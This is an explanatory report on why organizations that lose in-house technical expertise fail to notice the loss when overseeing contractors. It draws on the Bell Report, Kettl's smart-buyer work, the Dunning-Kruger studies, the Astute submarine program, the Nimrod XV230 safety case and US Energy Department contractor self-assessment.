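# Why buyers who lose in-house expertise fail to notice the loss

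## What a buyer must know to judge a contractor's work

Public agencies and private firms pay contractors to do much of their technical work, such as designing weapons, cleaning up polluted land and writing software. The agency or firm is the buyer, and it has to decide whether the work is good enough to accept. Its in-house expertise is the technical knowledge its own employees hold. A buyer with enough of that expertise to specify work, judge it and refuse it is called a smart buyer in the United States and an intelligent customer in Britain.

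When a buyer's experts leave, it loses its oversight competence, meaning the ability to detect serious faults in work that someone else has done. But contractors go on delivering, and managers go on holding reviews and signing forms, so the buyer often believes for years that its oversight still works, until an accident or a failed launch shows otherwise.

A great deal of money depends on a buyer's ability to judge a contractor's work. Resh (2025) told a committee of the House of Representatives that US federal agencies spent more than $694 billion on contracts in fiscal year 2022, and that their capacity to oversee those contracts had not kept pace. Private firms run the same risk. In *Contracting Fairness*, also testimony to Congress, the public-policy scholar Donald Kettl (2016) gave the example of the carmakers that had to recall vehicles because of faulty airbags from one supplier, Takata.

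### Specifying, choosing, monitoring and accepting

Inspectors from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) check whether the companies that hold nuclear site licenses can judge the work they buy. Their guide, *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024), defines an intelligent customer as an organization that can understand where and when it needs work, specify that work, set standards for it, supervise it, and review and accept the result.

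Specifying means turning a need into requirements that a contractor can meet and the buyer can check. If an agency wants a website where people can apply for a benefit, someone has to state how many people will use it at once, which other databases it must query, and what it should do when one of them does not respond. An official who has never seen a system fail in that way is unlikely to ask for protection against it, and a contractor who delivers exactly what the contract requires will leave it out. ONR's inspectors ask a licensee to explain how it arrived at its specification and how it decided that it needed outside experts.

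Contractors write proposals to win work, so a buyer has to tell a sound technical approach from a merely persuasive one, and a realistic price from an overly optimistic or padded one. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had trouble with prices in Superfund, the federal program for cleaning up toxic waste sites. The agency did not make its own estimates of what cleanup studies should cost, and GAO, the audit office of Congress, reported in 1988 that it therefore relied too much on the contractors' estimates.

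Monitoring takes a different kind of knowledge, because a progress report can show that a contractor has finished a task without showing that it was done well. ONR gives the example of a licensee that hires a contractor to prepare a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough to use. The licensee must be able to ensure that the contractor is qualified, follows an appropriate method and uses the correct data and assumptions. It must also understand the limits of the analysis well enough to challenge it.

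Acceptance is the buyer's last chance to refuse the work. The US Office of Personnel Management bought background checks on government employees from a company called U.S. Investigative Services and tied part of the payment to the number of clearances. Kettl told Congress that investigators later found the company had long been certifying unfinished checks as complete. A buyer who only counts finished files cannot catch this. Someone who knows what a proper background check contains has to read a sample of the files.

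ONR expects a licensee to know enough to question the contractor's work and lead the presentation of the safety case, but not necessarily enough to carry out the detailed analysis itself. The licensee may vary its scrutiny with the risk. Contractors who work inside the licensee's organization, under its training and procedures, may act as its intelligent customer, although ONR regards direct employment as generally the most secure source of competence. In separate guidance, ONR still expects smaller licensees, which often rely more on their suppliers, to have a strong intelligent customer capability.

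All of this is a regulator's view of what should be enough. ONR cites cases where decisions about contractors contributed directly to problems, including the construction of nuclear plants at Flamanville in France and Olkiluoto in Finland, and the 2010 Deepwater Horizon explosion. These cases are better evidence for the general concern than for any particular level of skill.

### From the Bell Report to the smart buyer

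The US government ran into the problem early. Federal spending on research and development grew from about $100 million a year in the late 1930s to more than $10 billion by 1962, and over 80 percent of the work was done outside federal organizations. In July 1961 President Kennedy asked for a review of this contracting. His budget director, David Bell, sent him the findings, now known as the Bell Report, on April 30, 1962. The Secretary of Defense and the head of NASA were among those who signed the covering letter.

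The Defense Science Board (1962), a group of advisers to the Pentagon, reprinted the letter in a report of its own. In it, Bell and his colleagues concluded that continued heavy reliance on outside institutions was in the national interest, provided the government had executives, scientists and engineers "fully qualified to weigh the views and advice of technical specialists". These officials had to be able to decide what work to commission, from whom and at what cost, and then evaluate the results. They also warned of a serious trend toward eroding competence in the government's own research establishments, partly because contractors were competing for the same scarce people. Bell's group wanted to address this with better pay for government scientists, more challenging assignments and fewer layers of review above laboratory directors, rather than arbitrary limits on contractors.

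The Bell Report says that a series of decisions to contract out important work, "each wholly justified when considered on its own merits", may together erode the government's ability to manage its programs. If so, a buyer might not notice the loss because there may be no single bad decision for anyone to object to. The Defense Science Board agreed with the observation but feared that the remedy would be supervision so rigid that officials would tell research contractors exactly what to do. That would shut out much of the creativity the government was paying for. Even so, the board wanted the government's laboratories to be able to serve as a "sophisticated buyer".

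According to *Government in-house talent and the Bell Report of 1962*, an Acquisition Talk blog post about a House hearing that July, Bell also argued that an agency cannot determine in advance which skills it must keep, because it learns this only by developing something. It therefore has to do some of the work itself, overlapping with what it contracts out.

Kettl's *Sharing Power* (1993) did much to popularize the phrase "smart buyer." Kettl studied Superfund, the Energy Department's production of nuclear weapons, a federal telecommunications contract and contracting by states and cities, among other cases. He concluded that government had often been a poor judge of what it bought, and that the problem was worse where markets were less competitive. Riordan's review of the book relays a contrast between pencils and nuclear submarines. Many firms sell pencils, and pencils are easy to standardize,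 so competition largely protects the customer. A submarine is hard to standardize and has few possible builders, perhaps only one, so the buyer must judge the product without much help from competition.

Kettl wrote that a smart buyer must answer three questions: what to buy, whom to buy it from, and what the government has actually bought. Vann (2011), in the doctoral dissertation *Institutional Dimensions of the Government's "Smart Buyer" Problem*, added that the buyer is seldom a single decision-maker. The program, contracting and budget offices each have a say in the answers, and each has its own rules and habits, so an agency can employ an engineer with the necessary expertise and still decide without consulting her.

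In his 2016 testimony, Kettl wrote that "being a smart buyer requires smart employees". He analyzed GAO's list of the federal activities most prone to waste and mismanagement, and found that half of the 32 areas then on it suffered from ineffective contract management, and that stronger contract management had been essential in half of the 24 cases that had come off it. This is decent evidence that contract management matters, but weaker evidence that engineers in particular do, since "contract management" covers negotiating and bookkeeping as well as technical judgment.

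### How expertise leaves

*Maintaining the Government's Ability to Buy Smart* (Wong, Horn and colleagues, 2000) describes how the US Army's research organizations lost scientists and engineers after the Cold War. Under mandatory staff caps, the number of Army scientists and engineers fell from 16,600 in 1991 to 14,330 at the end of 1998, or by about 14 percent. At the Army Research Laboratory, very few were under 30, which suggested to Wong and colleagues that the laboratory was hiring few new graduates. Caps and hiring freezes can do their damage slowly, because a laboratory that hires few graduates can seem well staffed until its experienced people leave and nobody is ready to replace them.

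Many left. About 65 percent of the departures from the laboratory between fiscal years 1993 and 1997 were voluntary, counting retirements, and only 8 percent were removals or layoffs. Managers can choose whom to lay off, but voluntary departures may well take the people other employers most want. Exit interviews at the Army's tank and automotive center suggested that many were going to industry for higher pay and more responsibility. If they join a contractor, the contractor gains the expertise the buyer loses. *Superfund Work Force Issues* (GAO, 1987) records that Superfund's staff turnover more than doubled between fiscal years 1985 and 1986, when the program was already struggling with skill shortages and a pay gap with the private sector.

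Employees who stay can still lose their skills. The Army's materiel command was already outsourcing about two-thirds of its science and technology budget when Wong and colleagues warned that too much more outsourcing would leave government scientists monitoring contractors' work while steadily losing the ability to do it. This is called deskilling, which means losing a skill, or never acquiring it, because someone or something else does the work. *Stop Outsourcing Know-How*, an opinion piece in Government Executive, argues that engineers develop competence by "doing," not "watching". It blames failed oversight for the Challenger accident and the collapse of the Navy's A-12 aircraft contract, but does not trace either one to a lack of engineers.

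Wong and colleagues surveyed 55 Army acquisition staff about what makes a good smart buyer. General engineering experience ranked highest and industrial experience lowest, with recent hands-on research and education in between, but no factor stood far above the rest. The respondents thought hands-on work mattered, though not more than everything else. However, managers had picked the respondents, and the survey collected opinions about good reviewers without counting the faults those reviewers caught.

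The Army also did little to reward the skill. None of its 27 research and development achievement awards for 1996 went to anyone for outstanding work as a smart buyer. Despite this, Wong and colleagues judged that the Defense Department's smart-buyer capability was still sufficient in 2000 and that the danger lay in the future. They may have been right, but staff numbers, ages and departures, which are easy to record, do not measure what share of serious faults the remaining staff would find.

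### Skill, access, authority and will

A buyer can also accept bad work because it lacks access, authority or will rather than skill, and accounts of failed oversight often don't separate these causes. Suppose a contractor's safety calculation for a nuclear site rests on a wrong assumption. The licensee's engineer lacks skill if she reads the calculation and fails to see the error. She lacks access if she never receives the calculation because the contract does not oblige the contractor to hand it over. She lacks authority if she spots the error but has no power to stop the work. She lacks will if she has that power but lets the error pass because the project is late and her manager wants no more delays.

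British nuclear licenses treat several of these separately, though it is harder for a license to require will. ONR explains that some license conditions require the licensee to obtain documents and records from its contractors, others require people whose work may affect safety to be suitably qualified and experienced, and another requires such work to be supervised by people the licensee has formally appointed.

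In real cases, buyers usually lack some of the knowledge they need to judge a contractor's work and also fail to act on what they do know. In 1988 GAO recommended that EPA finish compiling information on what cleanup studies should cost and make its project managers use it, which would have helped them judge contractors' costs. GAO also told the agency to stress again that its officers needed to challenge questionable spending by contractors. That second recommendation makes sense only if the officers could already challenge such spending and too often did not.

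One way to separate the four failings is to ask whether a fault would still get through if the reviewer had the data, enough time, the power to refuse and every reason to use it. If it would, the reviewer lacks skill. This report is about the loss of that skill and why it goes unnoticed. The other failings tend to leave traces, such as a refused request for data or an objection that a manager overruled, but a reviewer who does not recognize a fault has nothing to write down.

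There are three main explanations of why the loss goes unnoticed, and one opposing view. The lost-skill explanation is that noticing the loss takes the skill the buyer has lost. The paperwork explanation is that documents and audits keep showing that all is well, so nobody has cause to look further. The ignored-warnings explanation is that people inside do notice, as some did under NASA's Space Shuttle contract, but decision-makers never hear of it or do not act. The opposing do-without view is that the loss matters little because a buyer needs skill in contracting, not in engineering. This view draws on Kelman's working paper *Remaking Federal Procurement*, which builds on Kettl's call for a smart buyer.

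## First explanation: judging the work takes the skill that was lost

The case for the lost-skill explanation starts with some simple arithmetic.

### One count, two possible causes

Suppose a contractor makes 100 deliveries a year, and 20 of them contain a serious fault. The buyer's reviewers catch 80 percent of the faulty deliveries, so they send back 16 and let 4 through. Then the buyer cuts its technical staff, and the remaining reviewers catch only 20 percent. The contractor's work is as bad as before, but the reviewers now find 4 faults and miss 16.

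A manager who reads the annual figures sees rejections fall from 16 to 4. She would see the same fall if the contractor had improved to 5 faulty deliveries and the reviewers still caught 80 percent of them.

| Situation | Faults present | Detection rate | Faults found | Faults missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cuts | 20 | 80% | 16 | 4 |
| Reviewers got worse | 20 | 20% | 4 | 16 |
| Contractor got better | 5 | 80% | 4 | 1 |

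The number of faults found is the number present multiplied by the detection rate, and the manager knows only the result. If reviewers find four faults, there could be four in total and the reviewers caught them all, or 100 and they caught one in 25, or anything in between. She may also prefer to believe that the work has few faults, particularly if she approved the cuts. A gradual loss is even easier to misread. If the work contains 20 faults every year and the detection rate falls from 80% by ten points a year, reviewers find 16, then 14, 12 and 10, and the contractor appears to be improving.

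The buyer could eventually tell the two cases apart by the missed faults, since there are 16 in one and 1 in the other. But missed faults tend to surface late or never. A fault in a backup pump may show only when the main pump fails, and a structure with too thin a safety margin may never carry the load that would break it. If a quarter of the missed faults surface within three years, the buyer sees about four failures where it expected one at most. That is useful information, but it comes three years late, and the buyer may well blame the contractor and not its own reviewers.

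Rechecking a sample of accepted deliveries is a quicker way to tell whether the contractor has improved or the buyer's reviewers are missing more faults. After the cuts, 16 of the 96 accepted deliveries are faulty, or one in six. If an engineer with the old detection rate rechecked 30 of the accepted deliveries, she would probably find about four serious faults. If the contractor had improved, she would probably find none. The check takes little work, but the buyer must still have such an engineer and think to ask her. A buyer can also tell by planting a known number of faults and counting how many its reviewers find.

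### Absorptive capacity and lockout

A buyer without such an engineer could hire one if it knew that it needed to. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, offer a reason why it might not know. They define a firm's absorptive capacity as its ability to recognize the value of new outside information, assimilate it and put it to commercial use, and they argue that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows. They were writing about innovation, but a buyer faces a similar problem because it also has to judge technical knowledge that comes from outside.

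They started from research on how individuals learn. In one experiment they cite, students who already knew Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students for whom LISP was their first programming language. Firms likewise pick up much of their absorptive capacity as a byproduct of doing their own research or manufacturing, so a firm that stops doing the work also stops building the ability to judge it. This supports David Bell's argument to Congress in 1962 that an agency has to do some of the work it contracts out.

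Cohen and Levinthal call the extreme case lockout: a firm stops investing in a fast-moving field and never again takes in new knowledge from it, however valuable. They give two reasons. First, the firm's beliefs about the field stop changing because it does not see the significance of the signals that would change them. Second, new knowledge builds on old, so catching up later costs more, and a firm that does learn what it is missing may reasonably decide to stay out. As they put it, "the firm needs to have some absorptive capacity already to value it appropriately". For a buyer, the missed signal might be a test result that would alarm an experienced engineer but that a contract manager files.

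I think lockout is attractive as an explanation mainly because it does not require anyone to be foolish. Each year's decision not to invest can be sensible given what the firm believes that year.

Cohen and Levinthal also argued that firms with little absorptive capacity tend to be reactive, looking for alternatives only after they fail on a non-technical measure such as profit or market share. If buyers behave the same way, a buyer that has lost its engineers will start asking questions when a project is late or over budget, rather than when the design first goes wrong.

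A firm also cannot simply buy the capacity back. New staff and consultants may know the field but not the firm's particular needs and routines, many of which can be learned only by working there. Even one excellent specialist may not be enough, because her colleagues need some background of their own to understand her.

Lockout is plausible, but it is a theoretical argument. Cohen and Levinthal's statistical tests concerned how much firms spend on research and development, and they did not observe firms failing to notice that they had fallen behind. The argument is also weaker in slow-moving fields, where an engineer's knowledge from ten years ago may still be good enough to catch most faults.

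### Kruger and Dunning's experiments

Psychologists have tested more directly whether people without a skill can tell that they lack it. Kruger and Dunning argued in *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999) that the skills needed to do something well are often the same ones needed to judge whether anyone has done it well. Someone who does not know a rule of grammar will break it and fail to see the mistake in her own sentence or in another person's.

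Kruger and Dunning ran four studies with undergraduates at Cornell University. In the first, 65 students rated how funny 30 jokes were, and the researchers scored the students by how closely their ratings matched those of professional comedians. In the second, 45 students took a 20-question test of logical reasoning, and in the third, 84 took a 20-question grammar test. The students then estimated how they ranked against their peers, as a percentile from 0 to 99. After the logic and grammar tests, they also estimated how many questions they had answered correctly.

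The students in the bottom quarter greatly overestimated themselves each time. On the logic test, they ranked at the 12th percentile on average but put their scores at the 62nd. They thought they had answered an average of 14.2 questions correctly, but had answered 9.6. In grammar, they ranked at the 10th percentile and put their scores at the 61st. Students in the top quarter ranked themselves too low.

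A follow-up to the grammar study tested a task closer to a reviewer's. Four to six weeks later, Kruger and Dunning brought back 17 students from the bottom quarter and 19 from the top, and had each of them grade five other students' tests. The top group's grades had an average correlation of 0.66 with the true scores, against 0.37 for the bottom group. Over the five tests, the bottom group's grades were off by a total of 17.4 questions (about 3.5 per test), and the top group's by 9.2 (about 1.8 per test).

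When they graded their peers' tests, the top group saw that the others had done worse than expected, and raised their estimates of their own rank. The bottom group saw the same range of tests but did not lower theirs. If reviewers behave the same way, showing a weak reviewer some good work will not be enough to make her doubt herself.

In the fourth study, 140 students attempted ten logic puzzles, and a random half of them then received about ten minutes of training. Afterward, all the students went back over their answers and marked the ones they thought were right. Kruger and Dunning reported that improving people's skills helped them recognize their own limitations, so people who don't know they lack a skill can find out by learning some of it.

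### How much of the effect is statistical

The finding became known as the Dunning-Kruger effect, and statisticians and psychologists have argued about it ever since. One complaint is that measuring in percentiles makes the error look larger. PsyPost's *Everything you thought you knew about the Dunning-Kruger effect might be wrong* (2023) points out that people in the bottom quarter outscore, on average, just 12.5 percent of their peers, so if they guess the 62nd percentile, they are off by 49.5 points. The error is smaller when measured in questions. On the logic test, the bottom quarter overestimated their scores by 4.6 questions out of 20, or 23 percentage points.

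The more serious objection is regression to the mean. When people's guesses are only loosely related to their scores, those with very low scores will tend to guess too high and those with very high scores too low, even if both groups have equally poor insight. On Kruger and Dunning's logic test, for example, the bottom quarter guessed that they had 14.2 answers right and the top quarter guessed 14.0, though the top quarter's true average was 16.9. Neither group seems to have had much idea how well it had done.

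Kruger and Dunning anticipated this objection and argued that regression alone should make the top and bottom quarters miss by similar amounts, whereas the bottom quarter missed by more. In 2002 Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller answered that most people also think they are better than average. This raises everyone's guess, which makes the error larger at the bottom and smaller at the top, again without the unskilled being any worse at judging themselves.

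Kruger, Dunning and three co-authors then ran further studies in more realistic settings. In *Why the unskilled are unaware* (Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues, 2008), they corrected for measurement error and still concluded that the unskilled have less insight. Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact*, used different methods on a general community sample and found that people misjudged their own intelligence by about the same amount at every level of measured intelligence. However, Hiller (2023), in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, argued that this result probably came from how they had recoded their data.

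According to an article from McGill University, the psychologist Patrick McKnight used to teach the Dunning-Kruger effect to his students, but changed his mind after rerunning an analysis by Edward Nuhfer, another critic of the effect. McKnight concluded that the effect came from the way researchers measured it. Nuhfer did allow that experts misjudge themselves over "a narrower range", which matters to a buyer, who would much rather rely on people whose errors are small.

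The best test so far is in Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*. They repeated the grammar and logic studies online with 3,515 and 3,543 people, and compared two mathematical models of how people estimate their scores. In both models, a person starts with a belief about her own ability and adjusts it according to which answers she thinks she got right. She misjudges any given answer with probability ε. If p is her chance of answering correctly, her chance of believing that she answered correctly is

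(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

When ε is 0, she always knows. When ε is 0.5, the expression equals one half whatever p is, so she learns nothing from her impressions and keeps her initial belief.

In the first model, ε is the same for everyone. This is enough to make low scorers overestimate and high scorers underestimate, because everyone's guess gets pulled toward the starting belief. In the second model, ε falls as the score rises:

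ε = ε₀ − α × (score ÷ maximum score)

Here ε₀ is how often someone who got nothing right misjudges whether their answers are correct, and α is how much lower that rate is for someone who got everything right. If α is above zero, less skilled people are worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, as Kruger and Dunning claimed.

The second model fitted better in both studies, and the statistical evidence for it was strong even after a penalty for its extra complexity. But the difference was modest. The estimated error rate fell from 45 percent for someone with no right answers to 35 percent for someone with a perfect score in grammar, and from 50 percent to 35 percent in logic. The second model reduced the total squared error by only about 1 percent in grammar and 1.6 percent in logic. The two models differ most at the highest and lowest scores, which few people got even in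 samples this large.

I think a weaker version of the original claim still holds, in which most people judge their own performance poorly and the unskilled are somewhat worse at it than the rest. The popular version, in which the least competent are the most confident, does not follow from Kruger and Dunning's data, since the bottom quarter in grammar ranked their scores lower than the top quarter did. The grading result comes from only 36 students, but it is the most useful one for understanding buyers, and regression to the mean is less of a problem for it because it compares two groups' judgments of other people's work.

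Lack of effort does not seem to be the main problem either. Jansen and colleagues note that in earlier studies people did not judge themselves more accurately when they had an incentive to.

### From individuals to organizations

The students who scored in the bottom quarter on the grammar test may never have had the skill, and nobody told them their scores. A government agency that once had good engineers, by contrast, has personnel records, old review reports and retired staff who remember what a thorough review looked like. It can count how many engineers it has lost. It can also hire an outsider to check its reviewers, although it then has to judge whether the outsider is any good.

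An organization may also do worse than its members. Cohen and Levinthal argued that a firm's absorptive capacity is more than the sum of its employees' capacities, because it also depends on how knowledge passes between them. An engineer may see a fault but work for people who cannot follow her explanation. The experiments did not test this. They support one step in the argument, that less skilled reviewers miss more and are somewhat less aware of missing it. Whether the whole organization stays unaware depends on what else its managers can see.

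### The Astute submarines

The British Ministry of Defence gave up much of its submarine expertise in the 1990s, just before it ordered the new Astute class of nuclear-powered attack submarines. *Learning from Experience*, a 2011 RAND study requested by the ministry, describes what happened.

Hundreds of engineers and designers from the ministry and the Royal Navy worked on the initial design of earlier submarine classes. The ministry was the design authority, meaning it set the design requirements and was responsible for the result. A naval overseer with a staff of about 50 worked at the shipyard in Barrow, checking that the builder followed the design and approving small changes. A separate naval officer inspected each submarine before the navy accepted it.

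The government of the time wanted a smaller state and believed that private industry could do much of this work for less. The ministry abolished the offices of the overseer and the accepting officer. The corps of naval constructors, which had supplied much of the ministry's expertise, stopped recruiting. The ministry handed design authority to the prime contractor and adopted a policy of "eyes on, hands off". Its staff at Barrow fell to two naval officers and two civilians.

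In March 1997 the ministry signed a £2.4 billion contract with GEC Marconi, a company that had never designed a submarine. The ministry had assumed that only four of the 13 major systems would need a new design, but ten were new or heavily modified. Both sides also expected design software to save a great deal of labor, but it increased costs. Construction of the first boat began in 2001 with very little of the design complete. The problems came to light only in August 2002, almost five and a half years after the contract, when the program was already more than three years late and several hundred million pounds over budget.

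RAND concluded that the lack of staff on site had "blinded" the ministry to problems with the design and construction. I think the clearest sign of lost skill was the neglect of testing. The ministry and the navy had closed or shrunk the organizations that used to test new submarines, so the people who would have asked about testing were gone. The negotiators largely ignored the subject, and planning for tests did not begin until about five years after the contract.

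Still, Astute is not a clean test of the lost-skill explanation. The ministry knew it had lost staff, because it had cut them on purpose, but it misjudged how much the cuts would keep it from noticing. It also had at least one warning, because the contract price was below its own cost estimate. RAND's interviews suggested that people should have recognized the price as too good to be true, but both sides were in a hurry to sign before an election that might have ended the program.

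The ministry had given up access and authority as well as skill. Neither it nor the contractor had an effective system for tracking progress, so even an excellent engineer would have struggled to tell how late the design was. Without design authority, the ministry could not challenge the contractor's decisions, and RAND doubted whether it could have done much even if it had known about the delays. The project had other problems too. Almost 20 years had passed since the previous class, Vanguard, was designed, and employment at the yard had fallen from more than 13,000 to about 3,000. Better oversight might have revealed the delays earlier without preventing most of them.

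The ministry renegotiated the contract in 2003, took back some of the risk and later increased its staff at Barrow to more than 30. By 2009 the estimated cost was 53 percent above the original contract price, and the first boat was 57 months late.

In the early years, the contract had also rewarded the appearance of progress by paying the yard according to measures such as how much pipe and cable it installed. So the yard installed them before the design was finished, collected the payments, and later had to rip much of the work out.

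## Second explanation: the paperwork keeps reporting that all is well

On the Astute program, records of installed pipe and cable showed steady progress on a submarine whose design was unfinished. According to the paperwork explanation, a loss of expertise often stays hidden in much the same way, because contractors and officials keep producing reassuring documents after the buyer's engineers have left. That would explain why nobody orders a recheck of accepted work.

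### Michael Power's audit society

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, set out the theory behind this explanation in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditing in Britain had spread during the 1980s and early 1990s from company accounts to hospitals, universities and environmental management, and Power asked what these audits achieved.

Financial auditors cannot check every transaction a large company makes, so they began testing samples, and then relied more and more on checking the company's own controls, such as a rule that two people must approve each payment. This saves work, and it is sensible when the auditor understands accounts and can examine the books if the controls look weak.

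An auditor in a hospital or an engineering firm often cannot judge a surgical operation or a stress calculation, so she checks whether the organization has a procedure, whether staff followed it and whether they kept records. Staff then put more effort into producing records that an auditor can check. In Power's account, the audit mainly produces comfort. Managers and ministers feel reassured because a qualified person has looked, even if the work is unsound.

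Power also explained why experience does not correct the mistake. Nobody can easily observe what an audit achieves, because a year without a scandal may mean that the audits worked or that nothing would have gone wrong anyway. After a scandal, critics tend to blame the particular auditors and demand more auditing.

A check of this kind can leave a buyer knowing no more about faults than before. In the earlier example, 20 of the contractor's 100 deliveries have a serious fault. Engineers who catch 80 percent of the faulty deliveries and wrongly reject 5 percent of the sound ones accept 76 sound deliveries and 4 faulty ones. Their review cuts the chance that an accepted delivery is faulty from 20 percent to 5 percent. If reviewers instead check only whether the documents are complete, and 95 percent of deliveries pass whether they are faulty or not, they accept 95 deliveries, 19 of them faulty.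 The chance of a fault is still 20 percent, so the manager has learned nothing about the faults, but she has 95 signed approvals, compared with the 80 the engineers would have given her.

Power drew on the history and practice of auditing and did not measure how many faults audits miss. Real document checks are usually better than the one in the example, because a firm that keeps careless records may well do careless work. The theory fits best where a contractor can write good documents about bad work.

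### From inspecting the work to inspecting the file

A buyer can drift from examining the work to checking the paperwork through a series of reasonable changes. At first, its engineers examine the work and question the people who did it. Then the buyer asks for a written account of the analysis so that colleagues who weren't there can follow it. When engineers become scarce, it pays the contractor to write the account and has its own staff read it. Someone issues a template, and the staff begin to check only that every section is there, which takes no engineering training. Auditors then check that the staff completed their checklists, and a senior manager sees only a score.

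Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF) went through much of this in under ten years. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), written by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave after the loss of an RAF aircraft, describes the change in a chapter called *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*. In the 1990s the RAF's Chief Engineer personally chaired reviews at which the officers in charge of each aircraft type had to defend its airworthiness, or fitness to fly safely. A separate team of five officers worked full-time, visiting the engineering groups and sampling their decisions as well as their procedures. One former official recalled that you would "get skinned alive" if you did not know what was happening to your fleet.

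The Ministry of Defence abolished the Chief Engineer's post in 2000. The reviews stopped, and full audits became rarer, partly because some people thought they added no value. The remaining audits tended to check whether project teams followed procedures. The teams reported on airworthiness using a scorecard.

British railways had a similar problem. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) quoted Major Holden, a former railway inspector who had testified to the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash. Holden said that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. He thought they might have lacked skill or believed that a compliance check was all anyone wanted. The first possibility is the lost-skill explanation again, but if the second is right, the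 same auditors could have done better as soon as someone asked them to.

### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230 refueled from a tanker during a surveillance mission over Afghanistan. According to *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, an account by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, the crew received warnings of a fire in the bomb bay and smoke under the floor eleven minutes after refueling. Within a minute the fire had breached the pressure hull. The crew turned toward Kandahar and began to descend, but soon after their last radio call a Harrier pilot flying above them reported that the Nimrod had exploded. All 14 people on board died.

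Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refueling and caught fire on a very hot air duct. The manufacturers had fitted the original duct in about 1969, added a cooling pack in about 1979 and installed permanent refueling equipment in about 1989. BAE Systems, the manufacturers' successor, said the cause "will never finally be determined," according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. Most of the wreckage disappeared, but British and American air-safety agencies confirmed the main findings of the RAF's inquiry.

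The safety case should have identified the danger. BAE carried out the first two phases, the ministry's Nimrod project team carried out the third, and QinetiQ, a defense technology company, acted as independent adviser. The work took place between 2001 and 2005 and cost £400,000.

Haddon-Cave's executive summary calls the result "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE left 40 percent of the hazards "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified". The duct fire, Hazard H73, was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open or unclassified. Haddon-Cave said in his 2017 speech that the handover and sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session.

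The project team had put a relatively junior person in charge without adequate supervision. It did not read BAE's reports carefully, and it signed off the work. QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed representative to the crucial meeting and then signed off too, without reading any of the reports. QinetiQ had never clarified its role, a common problem at the time. In 2002 consultants found that people in the ministry took the "A" in "ISA," the title of the independent safety role, to mean adviser, assessor, assurer or auditor.

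The project team then assessed the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable." Haddon-Cave found that the team had "outsourced its thinking".

Haddon-Cave thought the deeper problem was a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. People who already assume an aircraft is safe tend to treat its safety case as a form to fill in. The 30-year record was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the permanent refueling equipment was only about 15 years old, the RAF had begun to use the aircraft much more heavily, and a hot-air duct had ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004. The air and ground crews at the Nimrods' base might have raised some of this, but they had no part in writing the safety case, and few of them knew it existed.

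BAE apologized and, in its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures.

### The cuts of 1998 to 2006

While BAE and the project team were writing the safety case, the ministry was trying to save a lot of money. A defense review in 1998 led to a 3 percent budget cut over three years and a further assumed saving of 3 percent a year. In 2000 General Sir Sam Cowan, the head of the ministry's new logistics organization, added a target of cutting its costs by 20 percent within about five years. Cowan told Haddon-Cave that the figure could have been 15 or 25 percent, and admitted that he had made no overall assessment of the risks. In 2002 the consulting firm McKinsey recommended cutting the organization's staff by 20 to 40 percent, and the ministry agreed.

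Engineers lost influence throughout the organization. In the 1990s, a non-engineer could hold a post in the engineering chain only if engineers held the posts directly above and below. But between 2002 and 2005, a navigator, a supply officer and a pilot supervised the leaders of aircraft project teams. The ministry also cut the staff who analyzed maintenance data, so the project teams had defect records but little capacity to look for trends in them.

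The official documents gave little sign that this was dangerous. The logistics organization's 2003 business plan listed 12 top risks, none of them about safety or airworthiness. Its safety report that year stated that airworthiness "has not been compromised", although the same sentence said that some modifications to improve airworthiness had not gone ahead for lack of money.

### Contractors who assess themselves

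The US Energy Department relies on its contractors' own assessments as a matter of policy. Its Office of Environmental Management is cleaning up 15 sites left over from nuclear weapons production and research, and spends about 95 percent of its $8 billion annual budget on contracts. Some contractors must run an assurance system, a set of processes for finding, reporting and correcting their own problems. Officials use the results to decide where to look more closely.

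GAO's *DOE Contracting* (August 2026) examined three of these systems. In their declarations for 2021 and 2022, the department's Hanford and Idaho field offices rated their contractors' systems effective. Neither office defined "effective" or gave criteria for it, and GAO could not work out how they had reached their conclusions. The Los Alamos office gave no rating and listed several concerns.

The contractors' performance gave reason to doubt the ratings. At Hanford, the contractor reviewed a sample of 33 issues from its two most serious categories and found that it had improperly closed and insufficiently documented 13 of them. At Idaho, the contractor recorded 15 radiological events in eight months, such as workers failing to wear radiation monitors. Because "effective" had no definition, these events could support either rating. An Idaho official used them to show how an assurance system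 can expose a worrying trend, but GAO pointed out that the system could equally count as ineffective, because the problem occurred 15 times before anyone identified the trend.

The contractors also had reasons to make their records look good. A 2023 review at Los Alamos found that staff were reluctant to log problems and that managers pressed them to rate problems as minor. That year, the field office listed improved participation in the assurance system as one of the contractor's strengths when it set the contractor's fee.

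Headquarters was supposed to check the field offices but had not carried out its planned assessments since 2020. Officials said they had sent people to help the field offices instead, because of shortages of staff and expertise. They did not know about the 15 events at Idaho, although the contractor said it had entered them in the department's tracking system and the field office said it had included them in a quarterly report to headquarters.

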